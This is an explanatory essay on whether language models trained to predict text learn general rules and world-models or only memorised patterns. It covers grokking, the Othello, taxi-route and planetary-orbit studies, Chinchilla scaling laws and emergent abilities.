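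Such mistakes add very little to the average loss. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A network that can't match pronouns to names gives "he" and "she" a probability of 1/2 each, which adds 1 bit to its loss. The sentence is 73 characters long, so this is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's figure of under 0.02. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, yet getting it right takes less than 1% off a loss of 2 bits per character. Contradictions between distant parts of a story add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen therefore expected the last small reductions in loss to need the most intelligence. He made a comparison with people, who can nearly all pick up a mug of tea and differ mainly in rare decisions, where a single mistake can put someone in prison.

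Branwen said the numbers were only illustrative, and they should not be used to infer what a system understands. His essay quotes a 1996 result in which a program reached 1.46 bits by counting sequences of characters, with no grasp of meaning. The human figure is even less reliable, because it comes from asking people to guess upcoming characters, which they don't practise. Skalse (2023), in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, points out that even GPT-1 was better than people at guessing the next word, though it was far worse than them at answering questions. A network can make up for poor reasoning with a superb memory for names and stock phrases, so two systems with the same loss may have quite different abilities.

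Branwen also estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.32 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed his units. His figure for GPT-2 is the base-2 logarithm of 10, which is in bits, while the formula he used for GPT-3 appears to give nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss would be 2.30, and the reduction would be about a quarter. If anything, this helps his broader argument, since it means GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller change in loss than he thought.

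### A table of sums compared with a rule

A table of the million sums of two numbers below a thousand would take about 11 million bits to memorise, because each sum lies between 0 and 1,998 and it takes about 11 bits to pick out one of 1,999 possibilities. For numbers below a million, the table would have 10¹² entries of about 21 bits each.

Converting bits into parameters requires knowing how much a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training transformers on random sequences. Random data contain no regularities, so a network can only predict them by memorising them. The researchers counted how many bits each trained network saved in describing its data, and enlarged the dataset until this number levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average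 only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for another family of small transformers. The choice makes some difference to the cost of the tables:

| Table of sums | Total size | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | At 2 bits | At 0.8 bits |
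|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to three digits | 11 million bits | 3 million | 5.5 million | 14 million |
| Numbers of up to six digits | 21 trillion bits | 6 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 26 trillion |

Even on the most generous figure, the six-digit table would need more than thirty networks the size of GPT-3. The rule that children learn works column by column and uses just 200 cases, which give the sum of any two digits with or without a carried 1. These cases take up less than 1,000 bits and work for six-digit numbers as well as three-digit ones. A network also needs parameters to line up the digits and pass the carry along, but it doesn't need a million times as many of them for six digits as for three.

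There are also stages in between, which fits Ngo's picture of a spectrum quite well. A network that uses the fact that 27 + 18 equals 18 + 27 needs only about half the table. It no longer treats every sum as a separate fact, though it has not learned to add.

For small amounts of data, however, memorising takes less space in a network than learning a general rule. Branwen guessed that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure. He described networks as "lazy", because the parts that memorise or rely on superficial cues learn fastest, and he thought that more abstract parts would prevail only if the data were large and varied.

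Limited space put fairly mild pressure on GPT-3. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a network that large, GPT-3 could store about 630 billion bits, or 2.1 bits for each of its 300 billion training tokens. Branwen estimates that its remaining loss was about 2.5 bits per token. In principle, it had room to memorise much of what it could not predict, but it had little chance to do so because it saw most of the text no more than once. By the same calculation, a more recent model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, has about 0.002 bits of space per token. The space argument therefore applies far more strongly to models like that one than to GPT-3, the system Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing.

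### Sums that are not in the training data

The comparison above overstates how much a memoriser must store, because it needs only the sums that appear in its training data, not the whole table. Suppose those data include 50,000 different sums of six-digit numbers. Each sum takes 21 bits for the answer and up to 40 more to identify the question. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them all would take fewer than a million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's total.

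This memoriser can't predict a new sum. If the next pair of six-digit numbers is random, the chance that it has been stored is one in twenty million. Memorisation works better on real text, since people write about round numbers and repeat the same examples. The argument for abstraction therefore depends on how often the text contains cases that are both new and predictable by a rule.

Whether a network trained on sums learns a rule or memorises answers also depends on how gradient descent responds to the examples. After each sum, gradient descent changes the parameters so that the network would have done better on it. Either storing the answer or improving a general procedure would achieve this. The next sum will strengthen the general procedure again, whereas a stored answer is strengthened only when the same sum recurs. This is a reason to expect the network to use a rule eventually if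 the rule applies often enough, but not a guarantee. Whether and when small networks switch from memorised answers to a rule, which researchers call grokking, has to be tested experimentally.

GPT-3's arithmetic gives mixed evidence. Its trouble with long numbers supported Yudkowsky's view that the model was shallow. But Branwen noted that it got markedly better at adding five-digit numbers when users put commas in them. GPT-3 received numbers in irregular chunks of digits, and the commas made the chunks more regular, so at least some of its failures were due to how the numbers were split.

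Skalse, whose post collects arguments for scepticism without fully endorsing them, illustrates the general difficulty with a lookup table that saves every passage it has seen along with what came next. With enough data and storage, its loss on ordinary text would eventually fall as low as anyone liked, yet nobody could build a general intelligence this way. Arguing only that networks will get there "eventually" is therefore not enough, because the same argument applies to the lookup table. Skalse compares this to trying to reach the moon by ladder, where each added length does bring you closer.

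So the argument needs a claim about inductive bias, which is a training algorithm's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the same data. Skalse gives an example of a bad inductive bias, in which a simple type of network has to copy a binary number from its input to its output. If all the training examples are odd, the last digit is always 1, and the network learns to output a 1 there whatever the input. It then gets every even number wrong. Learning to copy the other digits doesn't help it copy the last one, because each output has its own parameters and nothing links them into a single rule.

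This example is less worrying for transformers than for the network it describes. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so something it learns about copying in one place can carry over to another. Skalse acknowledges that transformers may partly avoid the problem.

Skalse also raises a doubt about representation that comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Fodor concluded that thought must have parts that can be recombined, as sentences do, and some people doubt that neural networks represent things in this way. One commenter on the post replied that digital computers get exact symbols out of continuous electrical currents, and another asked why the objection would not apply equally to brains. Skalse answered that networks could certainly represent such structures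 in principle, and that the issue is what gradient descent finds in practice, which experiments can address.

In the same discussion, Skalse suggested imagining a huge random forest (a method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees) trained on the same text as GPT-3. It would probably write impressively and keep improving with more data, but few people expect general intelligence from it, because it would probably do badly in situations unlike its training data. Language models might likewise be enormous collections of simple rules of thumb, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by shallow patterns. But a large enough collection might itself count as reasoning if it worked on new problems.

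### How much ability a lower loss brings

Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, and compared it to a magic trick. Theorists know of several algorithms that would solve any problem on a computer larger than the universe. Prediction could have been similarly impractical, needing more text than exists or networks vastly larger than anyone could build. Networks might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or abstraction might have required a different architecture, a doubt Yudkowsky shared. Branwen's answer to these doubts was that GPT-3 had worked. That answer is empirical and came after the event, so it should be discounted as much as Ngo's. Branwen also said he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear.

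The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted nearly all of the theory but rejected its conclusion in *larger language models may disappoint you* (written in July 2021 and published unfinished that November). Nostalgebraist granted that loss will keep falling with more computation and data, that it might fall all the way to the unavoidable randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities, but denied that this would happen fast enough to matter. The post suggested that most of the abilities people care about may depend on the final reduction in loss, which is too small to measure.

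A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the decisive steps of original scientific arguments make up one in every million characters of text, and that a network without scientific understanding has a loss 10 bits higher on each of those characters than a network with perfect understanding. Its average loss would be only 0.00001 bits per character higher. Branwen's observation that the last bits need the most intelligence therefore also counts against his argument, since training puts very little pressure on a network to learn abilities that reduce its average loss so little.

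According to nostalgebraist, larger models mostly became more reliable at things small ones could already do sometimes. The logarithm in the loss encourages this. Raising the probability of the right word from 1% to 2% reduces the loss by 1 bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. A network therefore gains more from becoming passable at everything than from mastering anything. Its skills should improve gradually and together, as the continuity view implies, but nostalgebraist did not think they were turning into reasoning. GPT-3 just wrote for longer before producing something senseless. In one sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, the headmaster Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital wing.

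In the post, nostalgebraist also questions whether GPT-3 was much more intelligent than its predecessors. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Worked examples improved GPT-3's translations from French, but another blogger's experiments suggested that they did so mainly by making it clear that the user wanted a translation. Both points weaken GPT-3 as evidence that lower loss brings new abilities. They don't show that it lacked such abilities, and nostalgebraist thought prompting was a poor way to find out. By November, nostalgebraist had withdrawn some claims and added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, included some sudden improvements as models grew.

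Figures published five years later weigh against the worry about the last sliver. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses that OpenAI reported for its own models, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. The reduction from 0.99 to 0.76 is less than a quarter, but it is large enough to measure. In 2021 nostalgebraist predicted that abstract reasoning in larger language models would amount to little. That prediction was wrong for the systems that companies built from those models.

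However, these systems had more than pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and to models that reason step by step before answering. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models with public parameters and the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of abilities rose about half as fast as scores at the frontier of public-parameter models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but isn't enough to forecast the effect of the reinforcement learning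 that follows.

OpenAI reports that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its loss, which is a problem for Branwen's account. If the remaining errors in prediction were mostly failures of reasoning, extra reasoning should reduce them. Reasoning may help at too few points in a text to affect the average, or models may need special training to use it for prediction. But it may also be that most of the remaining loss has little to do with reasoning.

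### Ideal predictors and trained networks

There is a precise result behind the claim about perfect prediction. For any source of text, a predictor's average loss on new text splits into two parts:

average loss = entropy of the text + divergence from the true probabilities

The entropy is the randomness that would remain even if a predictor knew the true probability of every continuation. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the predictor's probabilities are right in every context that can occur. Some texts pose a new mathematical problem and then solve it, and others report an experiment and then explain the result. An ideal predictor would have to give the right probabilities for these solutions and explanations too, so it would need some way to match whatever human reasoning contributes to them.

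The ideal predictor predicts what a writer would put next, including the mistakes, so it need not be truthful or even helpful. As nostalgebraist noted, much of the task is working out which abilities not to show, since a confused student's homework should continue with a confused student's answer. The result also doesn't cover contexts that never occur in the source, such as when a scientist faces a problem unlike any that people have written about. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about such cases.

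An ideal predictor could also imitate someone who pursues goals. Branwen argued that a network trained on text full of people making plans will learn to produce plans, and will act on them if somebody connects it to the right equipment. His example was SayCan, a robot that used a language model to work out the steps for fetching a can of Coke. His argument describes a possible route from prediction to agents, but it gives no reason to think those agents will be good at tasks that last for weeks.

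Real networks always fall short of the ideal, and the theorem doesn't determine the order or speed in which they learn. Commenting on OpenAI's loss figures, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Reasoning from the same training objective, Branwen thought a network might go through a sudden "phase transition" from memorised sums to real arithmetic, while nostalgebraist expected slow improvement almost everywhere. The pretraining argument is therefore compatible with both a sharp transition in the learned algorithm and Ngo's gradual one.

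## Evidence from small networks trained from scratch

Theory leaves open whether gradient descent finds rules or stores answers. This is hard to check for GPT-3 because nobody knows exactly which problems were absent from its training data. Researchers have therefore trained much smaller networks on data they made themselves. They know the rule behind every example, choose which examples to hold back, and can examine how the networks work internally because they are so small.

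### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

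The network got almost all the training questions right within 1,000 training steps. On the held-out questions, it improved very little until about step 100,000, and its loss even rose between about step 100 and step 100,000. For much of the run, its test results looked like those of a pure memoriser. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all the held-out questions right. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

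Networks do not always generalise. When the table was for x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised, even with 95% of the entries to train on. In another task, once the training share was down to 25% or 30%, the median time to generalise grew by 40% to 50% for each further 1% of the data removed. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and test questions rose more or less together.

### A rule for adding

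Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The network was trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830).

The network adds by turning a dial. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by turning through the first angle and then the second. More exactly, it converts the numbers *a* and *b* into sines and cosines, combines these with the identities taught in school trigonometry, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

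cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The number *k* sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. A single value of *k* barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 about 1.4.

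Removing any of these five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the rule the network used.

They then measured how much earlier versions of the network had relied on the five frequencies. Training fell into three phases, counted in epochs, or passes through the training pairs:

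- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learned its training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The rule gradually took over, even on pairs the network had already memorised, but its loss on new pairs stayed high.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The stored answers faded away, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

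*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the rule did not show in the test results earlier because "noise" from the memorised answers interfered with it. Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, eventually removed the memorised answers but not the rule, because the rule works with smaller parameters.

Ngo argued that networks are pushed to generalise when they lack the capacity to memorise, but this network had enough capacity to memorise its 3,830 pairs and did so early in training. It later found the rule because weight decay penalised the large weights that memorising required. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Power's division network generalised without weight decay, however, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

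### Was the change sharp?

The training algorithm stayed the same throughout, so a network can go from failing on new cases to solving nearly all of them without a new method. Grokking is a small counterexample to the idea of "a sharp transition" if that phrase means that researchers must first find a new training algorithm.

The other meaning was an abrupt change in the learned algorithm. The rule took 8,000 epochs to form, more than half the time the network took to generalise, and for much of that period it existed alongside the memorised answers. That looks a lot like Ngo's spectrum. But performance on new cases stayed flat and then shot up, which is the outward pattern a believer in a sharp transition would expect. This was only in one narrow task, however.

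The researchers could not have used the gradual change as a warning of the jump, either, because measuring it required knowing the five frequencies, which they got from the finished network. They also said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

How suddenly test performance jumps depends on the training conditions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not usually appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Linear regression does not reason, so a delayed jump in test performance is not in itself a sign of reasoning.

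### When networks generalise instead of memorising

More recent work has found the opposite order, in which a network generalises before it memorises. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. The models were trained on artificial sequences that follow a hidden grammar. With 256 training examples, the network produced valid sequences only by copying the examples. With 16,384, it first produced valid new sequences and only later began to memorise. The number of training steps before memorisation began was proportional to the number of examples, so a large enough dataset left time to learn the grammar first.

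Others have looked for the point at which memorisation disappears. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports two estimates of this point for a transformer trained on many variants of a task. Above roughly 5,000 to 7,000 variants, the transformer should settle on a general solution and never memorise. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), the share of a network's outputs that were new rose from 34% to 100% when the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 examples. For a larger network, it rose from 17% to 84%. Part of this effect comes from repetition, since the total amount of training was fixed and examples in the smaller datasets were repeated more often.

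These results support Ngo's claim that having more patterns to capture pushes a network towards general rules, which is the part of his argument that Yudkowsky had marked "Correct". They also fit the theoretical point that a bigger network needs more data before it shifts to general rules, because it has more room to memorise. But the shift can be fairly abrupt as the amount of data increases, and all these tasks had a simple rule to find.

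### Othello

Ngo next argued that patterns from the real world would lead to a world-model. Researchers have tested a small version of this with the board game Othello, which, unlike addition modulo 113, gives a network a world to model. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but one has to work through the game to know the colours.

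Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, written as 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about the board or rules. The model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model wasn't reproducing whole games from memory, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

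They then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal numbers until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc, and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the numbers alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Stored fragments of games can hardly explain that result, since no training game led to such a board.

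*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A probe that only takes weighted sums recovers the board with up to 99.6% accuracy when discs are labelled this way, but only 75% when they are labelled black or white. Late in the game, though, the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board, so it seems to use shortcuts as well. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the network's internal numbers also distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: playing on a full square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn.

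### Taxi routes

A network can predict accurately without having a good model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for trips through Manhattan, based on taxi records. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

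One network was trained on shortest routes between pairs of places. For pairs it had not seen, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every turn it predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, so by the standards of the early Othello work, it had learned the map.

The researchers then tested whether the network treated two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, as equivalent. A driver with a map would allow the same onward routes after either one, but the network did so in only 10% of the cases tested. It also coped badly with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

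The researchers also drew the map implied by the journeys that a network generated after training on random routes through the city. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers across other streets. Copying errors don't explain this, because when they added mistakes at the same rate to journeys from the true map, the result looked much more like Manhattan.

### Planetary orbits

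Physics offers a harder test, because the motion of planets can be predicted either from the shape of their orbits or from the law that explains that shape. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that grows with both masses and shrinks with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

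Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was close to Newton's, and in three the force did not depend on distance. A simpler method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

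A reasonable objection to this test is that the network could hardly have learned a planet's mass from positions, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly dealt with this by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and showing it a few of the correct forces in each test system, but the formula was still wrong.

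### Why the results differ

In the taxi study, the researchers gave the same tests to two Othello networks from the original work, one trained on random games and the other on human championship games.

| Training data | Treats two routes to the same state alike | Tells different states apart | Valid journeys or games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
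| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wanderings | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on random games passed every test, and the one trained on championship games failed almost completely. So the difference between the Othello and taxi results seems to come more from the training data than from the difference between games and streets. Expert players and efficient drivers use only a small part of the possible moves and routes, so a network can predict them without modelling the rest.

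The datasets also differed in size, with over a hundred times as many random games as championship games. But the network trained on routes for varied traffic did no better overall than the one trained on plain shortest routes, even though it had more parameters and 14 times as many training tokens. So the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount.

The tests also measure different things. In a 2025 study using Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave pretrained networks new tasks, with 100 examples each, whose answers depended only on the board. The networks tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, and did not generalise as if they were using the board. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had mistakes but still allowed the correct next moves, so the networks had learned enough of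 the board for the task they were trained on.

Here, having a "world-model" includes being able to answer questions outside the training task. The Othello network's internal representation of the board controls its moves even in positions that legal play could never produce, so it is more than a list of surface patterns. But it is not clear that training a network on a new question makes it use that representation, as a person who knew the game would.

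In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts a network's calculation at each move partly to help with later predictions, and this may also affect what the network represents. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" Othello network trained without this influence, which represented the board much less well. It was also worse at the game and less stable in training, so the missing influence may not be the only reason for its poorer representation.

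For the orbits, much of the trouble came from how the researchers presented the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens. It had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. In its internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Because the network couldn't represent distances accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

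Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks more stable. The networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when they could use a long record of past positions. When they could use only the most recent positions, they learned to represent forces, as Newton did. This was an easier problem, with one planet and a star of constant mass. The researchers also chose the restriction knowing that, in Newton's physics, the next position depends only on the current state.

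So transformers can learn something like Newton's law, but training them to predict orbits did not produce it when fitting an ellipse was enough. This is a gap in Ngo's argument, because several compact models may predict equally well, and only some of them help with new questions. The result is also some evidence against the claim that scaling is enough. In tests on simpler wave data, adding more data had diminishing returns and enlarging the network's internal codes hardly helped, while using fewer and coarser tokens helped greatly.

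### From toy networks to large models

Small experiments can refute general claims. The Othello study refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can never learn more than surface statistics, and the taxi and orbit studies refute the claim that a network which predicts very well must have a sound model of what it predicts. But these studies can't show how often each outcome occurs in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

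Grokking is probably a poor guide to when large models generalise. The addition network went through its few thousand examples 14,000 times before it generalised, whereas GPT-3 saw most of its text no more than once. With so little repetition, a large model is less likely to memorise everything first and find the rules afterwards. It also learns many things at once, so its average performance could rise smoothly even if it learned each one suddenly, at a different time.

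A "board" is harder to find in a large model because nobody has a complete and correct description of the world that text is about. Even for one addition task, researchers had to do a lot of work by hand to take the network apart. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) expect that the programs large networks learn will often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. They stress that two networks can do equally well on their training data and still behave differently elsewhere, so we can't tell from good predictions alone which kind of program a network has learned.

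The Othello comparison suggests that the answer may vary by subject, even within one model. People mostly write about what worked, such as finished proofs and successful experiments, and much less often about mistakes. On subjects where this is true, a model may resemble the network trained on championship games, handling familiar cases well but failing on unusual ones. Where people have also written about mistakes, odd cases and alternatives, the model has a better chance of learning how the whole subject works.

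## How performance changes with scale

Researchers cannot yet analyse a large language model as thoroughly as they did the small addition network, but they can train many models of different sizes and compare their performance. If pattern-memorisation gradually becomes general intelligence, performance should rise gradually as models grow. The loss falls very smoothly, but scores on particular tasks often stay flat and then rise sharply, and people disagree about what those jumps mean.

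### Early scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and to the data or computation used to train it. To find one, researchers train many networks of the same general design with different numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and record the loss each network reaches. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on fewer tokens.

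In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) measured how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, changes with scale. Their networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When training text was plentiful, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, while the network's proportions made little difference. On text of a different kind from the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell as the loss on the training kind of text fell. The team expected larger models to do better still. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of the largest network in the study.

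The team advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make the network larger. A developer with ten times the computation would make the network 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several developers followed this approach, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was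 trained with the same amount of computation.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited training text, so it is an estimate of the entropy of text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

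In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The DeepMind paper's margin of error was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably carried out fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponent *b* had also made the fit worse.

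| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio its other two methods of analysis recommended. The correction therefore brought the third method into agreement with them and did not change the practical advice.

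With the corrected constants, multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the size penalty to 0.45 (10^−0.348) of its previous value, but for a large model the penalty was already small. The next table applies the formula to a network the size of GPT-3, to the same network with ten times the parameters or ten times the text, and to the hypothetical system with 300 trillion parameters and ten trillion samples that Yudkowsky doubted would match a human.

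| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 0.027 | 0.132 | 1.98 |
| 175 billion | 3 trillion | 0.059 | 0.057 | 1.93 |
| 300 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.004 | 0.037 | 1.86 |

Using ten times more parameters lowers the loss by about 0.033, or 1.6%, so the model typically gives the right token about 3% more probability. Ten times more text would have lowered the loss more than twice as much. The constants come from DeepMind's text and its way of splitting text into tokens, so these are not GPT-3's real losses. The last row also extrapolates to a network almost 20,000 times larger than any in the fit.

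Even if the last row is right, it doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky's doubt was justified. The formula puts that system within about 0.04 of a perfect predictor, but the true distance could be much larger, because the standard error of E is 0.03 and the correction alone changed E by 0.12. The formula also doesn't relate any value of the loss to an ability such as designing an experiment.

The smoothness of these curves also depends on how carefully researchers train the networks. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that scaling laws hold for networks with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after a long search for good training settings, such as how far each step of gradient descent moves the parameters. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings per size, but could not find it with 4 or 16. Other researchers have proposed better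 formulas, including one in *Skaling* (2026) that had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting larger networks in one collection of training runs, though it was hardly better at the farthest extrapolations. Each formula describes a particular training method, and better methods can change the constants. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026 than it did before.

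### Emergent abilities

Chinchilla's results show that loss and ability are only loosely connected. The corrected formula predicts that its loss would be only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

Other abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematical word problems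 only when the model had roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

One of their cases is relevant to Yudkowsky's doubts about GPT-like architectures. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested, so the problem was a lack of scale rather than a flaw in the design. But in 2022 the largest models were still at chance on dozens of other tasks, so this case can't show that scale would fix every failure.

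### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If *p* is its chance of getting each digit right, and the errors are independent, its chance of a correct answer is p⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model gets steadily better at digits, but its score stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

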